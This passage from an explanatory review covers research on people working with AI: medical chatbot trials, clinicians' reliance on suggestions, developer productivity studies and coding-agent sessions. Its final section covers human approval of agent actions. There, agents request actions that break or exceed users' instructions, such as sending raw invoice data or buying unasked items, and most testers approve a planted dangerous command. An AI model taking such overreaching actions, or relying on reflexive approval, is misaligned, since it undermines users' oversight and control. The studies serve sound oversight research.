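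The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. In two others, it gave too much weight to a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. One model recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation.

It can be hard to tell whether the user or the assistant made the mistake. Two people described the headache scenario, a bleed around the brain, to GPT-4o in very similar words. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a well-known warning sign of such a bleed, though Bean and colleagues treat the difference in advice as inconsistency. The first person left out a vital fact, but most doctors would have asked about it, and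 GPT-4o did not ask before giving its advice.

Participants also had trouble using good suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were right, which is only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. When asked to explain their choices, two people seemed to have judged the model as they would a person, and one said it "seemed pretty confident". A few handled the model well. One participant redirected it after it misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, and another withheld some information to test its suggestions.

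### Why simulated patients missed the problem

Bean and colleagues also tested whether a language model could stand in for the human participants, which would let developers look for these failures more cheaply. In 300 conversations, GPT-4o played the patient and a language model gave advice. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants. How well they did on a scenario was unrelated to how well people did on it. They also varied much less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

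The simulated patient was a model given the same scenario as the participants and instructed to use everyday language and pretend it had no medical knowledge. Because it still had medical knowledge, it may have been better than the participants at picking out the relevant symptoms and recognising a good suggestion.

Simulated users are also unreliable in tests outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and showed too little frustration or ambiguity, which made the assistants look more successful than they were with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an assistant's success rate on shopping tasks changed by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. Their simulations overestimated success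 on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones.

The models' scores on exam questions were no better at predicting how people would do with their help. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical licensing benchmark questions about the same conditions as the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded on the matching scenario.

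### Would newer models do better?

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes like the mixed-up phone numbers. They could also get some of the missing information by asking for it. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Webster, Virmani and colleagues, 2025), Google researchers built a health assistant that asks about missing details before it answers. People rated it more helpful and relevant than an ordinary assistant, though these ratings don't show whether people made better decisions with it.

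Tests of newer medical chatbots have mostly not measured how much ordinary users would leave out or misunderstand. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined a product that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using 60 cases written by clinicians. The product recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) objected that the test forced the chatbot to choose from four options and prevented it from asking questions, and tested five newer models with messages worded as a patient might word them. In both studies, the researchers decided what the chatbot would be told.

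*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that on most biology tests the best model alone scored higher than novices who used models, although on one test the novices beat every model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) suggests that benchmarks overstate how much models help beginners, because experts write the questions. A beginner may not know what to ask next or notice that an answer is incomplete. Both problems appeared in Bean and colleagues' transcripts, and a model that knows more medicine or biology would not necessarily solve either.

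### Doctors with an assistant

Doctors can also do worse with an assistant than the assistant does alone, even though they should have an advantage over the public because they know which facts matter and can judge a diagnosis. In an early trial in late 2023, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference well within chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

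"Alone" is slightly misleading here, because the researchers had refined GPT-4's instructions and given it each case in full, while the physicians had to work out for themselves how to use it. The physicians may have asked poor questions or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not test either explanation.

A trial with a newer model isolates the second one. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave 97 clinicians complex kidney cases. Those in the AI group answered first, then saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5, without having to write a prompt, and could revise their answer. Clinicians corrected their answer in only 85 of the 178 cases where they were initially wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right.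 Of 69 first answers that were right, just one became wrong after a wrong suggestion. These clinicians lost far more correct answers through under-reliance than through over-reliance, which was the most visible problem in the trials with planted errors.

The AI group still did much better than the control group, with the right diagnosis among its top three in 57.5% of cases compared with 37.2%. This comparison is a safer estimate of the AI's benefit than the larger improvement within the AI group, from 25.4% before the suggestion to 57.5% after it, because that group's first answers were about 12 points worse than the control group's. People may make less effort when they know help is coming.

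In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 questions about skin disease, saw the answer and sources from a tool that searches medical texts, and could then revise their answers. Their accuracy across the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the study's counts imply that the tool alone was right in 87.5% of them.

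In 171 decisions, the tool was right and the physician was wrong at first. In another 48, the physician was right at first and the tool was wrong. The physicians rejected 31 of those 48 wrong answers from the tool (65%), but they also rejected 61 of the 171 right ones (36%). Their rejection rate was therefore 1.8 times as high for wrong answers as for right ones, and it had to be more than about 3.6 times as high for them to beat the tool.

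The physicians also tended to be wrong on the same decisions as the tool. Their first answers were right in 71% of all decisions but in only 52% of those the tool got wrong, so they had fewer chances to catch its errors than if the mistakes had been independent. Sources made some of the tool's errors harder to resist. Physicians who had been right at first gave up their answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported the tool's wrong answer, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no such support.

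A more structured way of working can bring doctors closer to the AI's score. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, reused Goh and colleagues' cases and scoring with 70 clinicians. The clinicians pasted the full case into a customised GPT-4, which produced its own assessment and could compare it with theirs point by point. They scored 82% or 85%, depending on whether they or the AI gave an opinion first. The AI alone scored 87% or 90% (the paper's results and abstract differ), which was not significantly higher.

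| Trial | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Only the first two rows use the same cases and scoring. In all four trials the AI alone had the highest score, but in the three newer ones the clinicians clearly benefited from the AI's help.

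Results also depend on the task and the format of the advice. In *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients' care, and those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it but took about two minutes longer per case. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model diagnosed 77.5% of cases correctly, compared with 32.4% for students without one. But in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a model's standard answers gave physicians reading radiology cases no significant advantage, although some other formats worked better.

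The students' result suggests that people don't need full professional expertise to benefit. Some medical knowledge may be enough to describe a case properly and recognise a good answer, but the trials differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### When pairs win, and what better models change

When a person and an AI do better together than either does alone, the person is usually better than the AI at the task, as with the bird images, or at part of it. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order. When a mathematical ordering method and a language model made recommendations and a person made the final decision, the results were about 10% better than when the person or the language model worked with only the method.

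Dividing the work between the person and the AI may also help. In the 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, experiments that gave each a different part of the task tended to have better results, relative to the stronger of the two working alone, than other experiments did. The researchers see this as an idea to test further, because those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways.

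As models improve, people find it harder to add anything by accepting or rejecting the models' answers. The table extends the worked example, again using 100 questions and independent errors.

| AI alone | Person alone | Only the AI right | Only the person right | Ratio needed to beat the AI | Best possible pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 32 | 12 | 2.7 | 92 |
| 95 | 60 | 38 | 3 | 12.7 | 98 |
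| 95 | 90 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 99.5 |

If the AI improves from 80 right answers out of 100 to 95 and the person stays at 60, the most the person could add falls from 12 right answers to 3. To break even, they would also have to reject the AI's wrong answers at almost 13 times the rate of its right ones, and the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study managed only 1.8 times. An expert who gets 90 right alone would need a much lower ratio. A better model therefore helps the person more, but the person's review adds less unless their own ability keeps up or they have information the model lacks.

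In medicine, patients often have information the model lacks. The models in Bean and colleagues' trial reached 94.9% because doctors had already written down every relevant fact. Someone who falls ill at home has no such description to paste in. A better model might prompt the patient to say whether a headache came on suddenly, but only the patient can supply that fact.

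## How does the assistant's place in the work change the result?

An assistant's usefulness depends partly on when its advice arrives, whether people must ask for it, how much time they have, who reviews the work and what their employer rewards. A network of clinics in Kenya changed several of these conditions while keeping the same model, and its clinicians then left about half as many serious warnings unresolved. Among programmers and analysts, the apparent benefit of AI also depends on whether researchers measure speed, finished work or how well the person understands that work.

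### Who goes first, and when the advice arrives

An organisation can have the assistant answer first and the person check it, or the reverse. People who answer first can compare the advice with their own view, but they may cling to that view, as many clinicians did in Bentegeac and colleagues' study. People who see the assistant's answer first may never form their own view. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the order made little difference to the scores.

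Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has clinicians do their work before an AI assistant checks it. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda built AI Consult, a tool that reads the officer's notes and points out possible errors.

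In the first version of the tool, from February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to get advice, which they did in about 60% of visits. Penda's reviewers saw clinicians ignore correct, practical advice in many cases. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. Clinicians had left their notes unchanged in 62% of them, although the tool's guidance nearly always agreed with local guidelines.

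The same physicians judged that the tool had made a harmful recommendation in 115 of the cases (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. So clinicians seem to have ignored much of the good advice while keeping more than half of the harmful advice. The contrast would be less stark if the tool had merely endorsed what the clinician had already written, as may have happened in some of the 67 cases. Penda's own reviewers had found no unsafe advice in an earlier sample of 100 cases. If the true rate were 7.8%, the chance of finding none in a sample that size would be less than one in a thousand, so the two sets of reviewers probably had different standards of harm, or the tool had changed in between.

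Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that clinicians no longer had to ask for advice. It now runs whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician may open or ignore. A red warning pops up, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but can overrule it.

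Timing mattered a good deal. Penda first ran the check only when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back. Penda also chose GPT-4o over slower reasoning models because a better answer would have been of little use after the decision. The green tick was useful because, without it, clinicians sat waiting in case a warning was coming.

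### The same tool before and after coaching

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. For the other clinicians, the tool ran invisibly and recorded the warnings it would have shown, so Penda could see what happened to the same kinds of problem without a warning.

Penda's main indicator was the share of visits "left in red", where the tool's last check of some part of the notes still produced a red warning. At the start, this share was 35% to 40% in both groups, and clinicians who could see the warnings were hardly more likely to resolve the problems than those who couldn't.

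From 1 March, Penda's managers set out to change this. A respected colleague at each clinic explained the tool and coached the others. Managers told clinicians how often they left visits in red and how they ranked among their peers, and praised those who used the tool well. Some clinicians had been writing their notes after patients had collected their medicines, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. Its engineers had also cut the average response time to under three seconds and adjusted the thresholds to reduce needless warnings. The share of visits left in red fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest.

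A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits. The table shows how much less often clinicians with the tool made errors than those without it.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
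| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

These are relative reductions. The study's figures imply that in the second period, the physicians still found treatment errors in about 49% of visits with the tool, compared with 57% without it. In the first month, the reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. The confidence intervals for the two periods also overlap, so it is less certain that the reductions grew between periods than that they occurred in the second.

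Korom and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that active coaching matters, and the fall in unresolved warnings supports this view. But Penda changed the speed, the thresholds, the coaching and the social rewards at about the same time, so nobody can separate their effects. No group received the coaching without the tool, and clinicians might well improve without the tool when their managers start taking an interest in their notes.

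Clinicians who know their rank on an indicator may also learn to write notes that score well on it. The physicians on the panel saw only the notes, so they could not tell better care from better record-keeping. Their judgements were at least consistent with the indicator, as they found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the tool last rated the treatment red and 34% where it last rated it green. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

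### A trial without extra incentives

A randomised trial began four days after that rollout ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. This time nobody offered extra incentives to use it.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the 4,654 whose clinicians didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment presumably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the group with the tool and 9% in the group without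 it.

The notes improved more clearly. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that experts approved of the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were each about 1.7 times as high when the clinician had the tool. The tool made no detectable difference to how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly, but spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient, while the model cost 4 cents per patient to run.

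Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red warnings, and the experts considered 918 of them safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 195 warnings fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all. The experts thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 716 cases. Only 82 warnings lacked the experts' approval, so at least 634 of the unjustified choices involved sound advice. Under-reliance therefore remained common even though clinicians no longer had to ask for the advice.

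The two Penda studies measured different things, so they can't be treated as a comparison between coaching and no coaching. Some clinicians in the trial's control group may also have used the tool that spring and learned from it, which would have made the trial's two groups more alike. During the earlier rollout, clinicians with the tool had begun to avoid red warnings before receiving any, and the share of visits that started in red fell from 45% to 35%.

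Fourteen days is also too short to reveal some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who credits the tool with helping her find a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment. Finding such a defect could greatly help the child without changing whether treatment failed within two weeks. The trial would also have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest effects on rare events such as deaths.

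### Developers who felt faster

Software developers can usually decide when to use an assistant, and they may be poor judges of whether it saves time. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested this between February and June 2025 with 16 developers who had long experience of the open-source projects they worked on. Each developer listed their upcoming tasks, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

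Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to speed them up, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by about 20%. On a task that would have taken an hour without AI, they would have spent about 71 minutes while believing they had spent about 48. Their sincere answers would have misled a company that asked them whether to keep paying for the tools.

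The result applied to experienced developers working on code they knew well with the tools of early 2025, and METR's later data suggest it no longer holds. In August 2025, METR began a second study with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more), though both intervals include no effect.

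METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the other six. AI would save 20% of the total time, but if the developer submits only those six to the experiment, the measured saving will be zero. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove away more of the people who least wanted to give up AI. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

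METR has since tried other methods, including a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When respondents were asked how much more valuable their work had become, their median estimate was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that the project hardly needs and that would once have taken far too long. AI saves time on building the dashboard, but the researcher would not have spent that time without AI.

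METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 result. METR could look at published work by two of the seven people who claimed the largest gains, and it concluded that both had overstated the improvement. But misjudgement explains only part of the gap between a reported threefold speed-up and the modest savings in the second experiment, because the survey covered different people a few months later, and only about 2% of those METR emailed replied.

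METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot study that gave everyone AI, which avoids the problem of people who refuse to work without it. Participants were randomly assigned one of two Claude models and had eight hours of their own working time to make a model-training script run faster. Those with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone did the same task, so nobody could hold back the tasks that suited AI best. However, an employer can't use the pilot to compare either model with no AI at all, and it covered only one task.

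### Understanding the work or finishing it

Time saved is worth less if people can't tell whether the finished work is sound. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company think aloud while doing the same data-analysis task with the same AI agent. They were data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers, five of each. The task came from a hiring test that data scientists normally had several days to complete without AI, but everyone in the study had 30 minutes.

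Participants had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, using data that, as the instructions stated, did not record who had left. An agent given the whole task at once tends to make up poor labels. For example, it might mark everyone with few meetings and few emails as having left, then train a model to predict leaving from meetings and emails. This problem, which data scientists call label leakage, lets the model score above 90% by recovering the rule that produced the labels, without learning anything about who actually leaves.

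The researchers graded each notebook (the document containing the code, results and explanation) separately for completeness and validity, which included whether it avoided leakage. They also asked participants what their model predicted, what information it used and what was wrong with it, except for two people who had not got far enough. The seven people who understood their work best had notebooks that were 30% complete on average, compared with 76% for the other eleven. The notebooks of those seven were somewhat more valid, at 62% against 51%, but that difference could be due to chance.

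One data scientist scored 100% for understanding and 12.5% for completeness, while two designers produced complete notebooks but showed no understanding. One of these designers sent the agent only two prompts: a copy of the task and a question about whether the result met all the requirements. The designer remarked that completing the task well "is a different question entirely".

Of the 15 notebooks that contained a trained model, 11 had label leakage. None of the people who submitted those 11 noticed, including four who counted as experts. Two participants finished everything and had the agent check its own work, but the check didn't help either of them.

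Participants who reported more trust in AI before the session were more confident in their output (a rank correlation of 0.68), more engaged and more satisfied. But their notebooks were not significantly more complete or valid. A manager who judged the notebooks by how confident the participants sounded would therefore have learned very little about the quality of the analysis.

People's descriptions of how they worked were not much better as a guide. Ma and colleagues used a five-point scale to compare how involved people said they usually were with how involved they were in the session. The less expert participants overstated their involvement by about one point on average, while the experts were close to accurate. Some of the mismatch may have arisen because the question was about their usual work and the session's task was unfamiliar.

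The study included only 20 people, all from one company, so it can suggest explanations but not confirm them. It also can't show that understanding causes slow work. People who explored the data had less time left to finish, and the 30-minute limit made that trade-off unusually severe. Given a whole day, the data scientist who completed 12.5% of a notebook might have produced the best one. Ma and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI narrowed the gap between experts and others when time was short, and widened it when time was unlimited.

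### Expertise in 400,000 coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) seems to point the other way. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. Users who appeared to be novices reached what Anthropic calls verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

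Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. The agent took about 12 actions in response to an expert's prompt, compared with five for a novice's, so these experts got a lot of work out of it. In Ma and colleagues' study, by contrast, experts' notebooks were about 15% less complete than novices'.

| | Ma and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
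| Task | One unfamiliar task for everyone | Whatever users wanted to do |
| Time | 30 minutes | As long as users chose |
| Expertise | Questionnaire before the task | Claude's reading of the transcript |
| Success | Marks for completeness and validity | Claude's judgement, plus evidence such as passing tests, saved code or the user's approval |

The contrast is smaller than it seems, because the figures of 30% and 76% compare people by how well they understood their work, not by expertise. Some experts in Ma and colleagues' study handed over nearly everything and understood very little. One passed the task to three subagents and ran out of time before he could review their work.

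That man counted as an expert by his questionnaire answers, but Claude would probably have rated him differently. It judged expertise by how precisely users gave directions, what they asked it to verify, and whether they corrected it or it corrected them. Someone who pastes in a task and waits shows little of this, however much they know. Anthropic's rating may therefore reflect how skillfully users steered the session more than what they knew, and it would be less surprising that skillfully steered sessions succeed.

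The ratings of expertise and success may also overlap. A user who asks the agent to run the tests looks more expert, and if the tests pass, the session has the evidence to count as a verified success. An equally good session without tests would score lower on both. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value and month, which addresses some other explanations but not this overlap.

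Anthropic's measure of success would not have exposed the problem that Ma and colleagues planted, either. A notebook with data leakage runs without errors and reports high accuracy, and the user may tell the agent that it looks great. Judged from the transcript, the designer who wrote two prompts could have counted as a success and the careful data scientist as a partial one, so Anthropic's measure might have favoured the novices even more. The time limit and the choice of task are therefore probably more important to the contrast than the definition of success. People doing their own work know what they want, can stop when it is done, and already understand much of what Ma and colleagues' participants had to learn in their half hour.

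Neither study followed the work after the session ended. Anthropic can't see whether people kept the code, and it has a commercial interest in the result. But its sample is very large, and its finding that most of the benefit comes from moving beyond novice level is useful to employers. A working knowledge of the subject may be enough to direct an agent, though Ma and colleagues' results suggest it may not be enough to catch the agent's less obvious mistakes.

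### Who reviews the extra work

Someone who hands in work they don't understand leaves a colleague to check it. Ma and colleagues use the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks complete but is of low quality. Their leaky notebooks are a good example, because a manager who received one would see tidy code, charts and an impressive accuracy score.

Reviewers can miss such errors as easily as authors. Ma and colleagues also asked their participants to criticise a finished analysis without AI. About 70% objected to it leaving out people who had not adopted the software being studied, a decision stated in the text. Nobody noticed that the text described a negative correlation when the numbers above it were close to zero. To catch that error, a reviewer had to compare the claim with the numbers, which takes longer than just reading the text.

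Records from software companies show the effect on reviewers. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms and compared how output changed at those that adopted AI tools earlier and later. After firms adopted coding agents, their developers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests (blocks of code sent to colleagues for review). But the number of finished pieces of work did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%.

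Chen and Stratton trace the difference to code review. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often ended in a request for changes. Suppose a team submits 100 pull requests a week and its reviewers can only just keep up. If submissions rise to 123 and each review takes 10% longer, the reviewers will get through only about 91 a week, and the queue will keep growing. Hiring more reviewers or giving developers time to check their own code first might help the team more than a faster agent would.

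The comparison assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed alike, which may not be true if firms adopt agents when they are about to expand. The records also can't show why reviews became slower. The agents' code may have been worse, developers may have understood it less well and answered questions about it more slowly, or reviewers may have been more suspicious of it.

What an organisation rewards probably affects all of this. A company that counts lines of code or finished notebooks encourages people to work as the two designers did. One participant, also a designer, said he would not hand over a vaguely defined task in one go if he had to present the result to leadership and answer for it. Asking authors to explain their work in person would reward understanding but slow the work somewhat. Reviewers could use their time better if authors told them which parts an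 agent had written and which they had checked themselves. People have little reason to volunteer this if they expect their manager to think less of them for using AI.

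## Do people catch an agent's mistakes when they must approve its actions?

People usually don't catch an agent's mistakes when approval prompts are frequent and show little more than a command. Anthropic planted one dangerous command among the requests that 1,053 paid testers had to answer, and about one tester in seven refused it. People did better in two smaller experiments with fewer prompts, but they still approved a quarter to two thirds of the actions that broke or exceeded their instructions, depending on the design.

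A permission prompt lets the user check an agent's action before it happens, whereas a colleague reviewing code sees it after the agent has written it. The user can still stop an email from being sent or a file from being deleted, but only if they can tell what the agent is about to do.

### What a prompt shows and what it leaves out

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt contained a line of shell code that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and then searched the file for both words. Only someone who could read the code would know that its effect was to change one word. Shorter commands can reveal even less. When a command runs a script, the user approves everything in the script but may see only its name.

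Most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Users get more information at other points, such as a preview of the changes when an agent edits a file or an outline of the work when it proposes a plan.

An approval prompt can be easy to read and still leave out information the user needs to judge the action. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues give an example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the auditor. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv and later asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. Neither the recipient nor the file name looks wrong. To spot the problem, the user has to remember the restriction and know how the agent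 built the file several steps earlier.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the missing information matters. They split 80 volunteers into four groups of 20, and each group used a different kind of prompt. Each volunteer reviewed 12 requests from an agent, six of which violated the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
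|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts as the row above, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last version described what would happen if the user approved, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It left the user to judge whether the instructions allowed this. It did 7.9 points better than the log after adjustment, but the difference could be due to chance (the interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse). Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all.

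The extra information made people slower and perhaps a little more likely to refuse legitimate requests. Half of the requests in this experiment were unsafe, which makes the extra information look more worthwhile than it would be in ordinary work. If only 10 in 1,000 requests were unsafe and people behaved as they did here, replacing the shortest prompt with the one in the last row would stop about three more unsafe actions, but it would also lead to about 58 more refusals of legitimate ones and add nearly five hours of reading. That could be worthwhile if one of the three would have wiped a production database, and a waste of time if all three were trivial.

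### The approval rate and the planted command

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The company takes this as a sign that many people click through by reflex. Researchers use the term "approval fatigue" for the decline in attention that comes with answering many prompts.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most of what an agent asks to do is harmless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through the company's API appeared to be irreversible. If 30 of 1,000 requests deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 97%, but so does someone who refuses 30 at random and catches, on average, about one of the bad ones. The agreement rates in the first section had the same weakness.

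Changes in the approval rate are just as hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier approval rate of 93% for the same product. Refusals may have fallen since then because users pay less attention, or because the agent makes fewer bad requests.

A planted command gives stronger evidence because the experimenter knows it should be refused. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Automated checks caught far more of the same commands.

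Some testers probably noticed the danger. If they refused ordinary requests about 3% of the time, as Claude Code users do, they were four or five times as likely to refuse the dangerous one. But far too few refused it for the prompt to be much protection by itself.

About 17% of testers refused a dangerous command that came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start.

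Anthropic published these results to justify a change to its product. From 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans would by default use an automated check instead of asking the user to approve each action. Anthropic therefore had an interest in showing that human review is weak. Its article doesn't list the planted commands, so outsiders can't judge how obviously dangerous they were.

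The testers were not working on their own projects either, so they had none of their own files to lose. They may have reasonably assumed that the vendor had made the test environment safe. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of practitioners said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. But people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual. Developers protecting their own code might well stop more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but they would have to stop almost four times as many to reach even half.

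### Fewer prompts in plainer language

People refused many more bad requests when they had only a few to answer. Even with the shortest prompt, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found a similar result with people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task.

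The 34 people who had to approve every action approved 40.3% of those seven, while 94.1% of the actions the task required went ahead. They paid some attention to what each action was, approving a call to the airport to confirm the flight 88% of the time but a public post saying the user was travelling only 21% of the time. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, because Yan counted anything outside the assigned task as overreach, and a traveller might be glad of a $12 insurance policy they hadn't asked for.

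Reviewing requests was easier in both experiments than it was for Anthropic's testers. Participants answered 12 or 18 requests, and reviewing them was the whole task rather than an interruption to other work. Bad requests were also common enough to keep participants alert, but they are presumably much rarer in real work, so an ordinary user's attention may be closer to the testers'.

Yan also tried reducing the number of prompts. For 44 participants, a model approved the safest actions and left 10 for them to decide, including all seven that went beyond the task. They approved those seven 46.1% of the time, so fewer prompts did not make them noticeably stricter. The session may have been too short for participants to tire.

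Another 35 participants set rules in advance for categories such as spending money or deleting things, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The strictest people may have chosen "never" and so seen fewer prompts, which would raise that percentage. But even counting the actions that the rules blocked or allowed automatically, 60% of the overreaching actions went ahead, compared with 40% when people approved each action separately. Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later than the others, so the comparison is not fully randomised.

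### Reviewing plans instead of single actions

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, 13 times the rate for single actions. Anthropic suggests this is because users look at plans more closely. This is plausible because users see a plan while they are still thinking about the task, can follow its language, and can easily change it before the agent has done the work.

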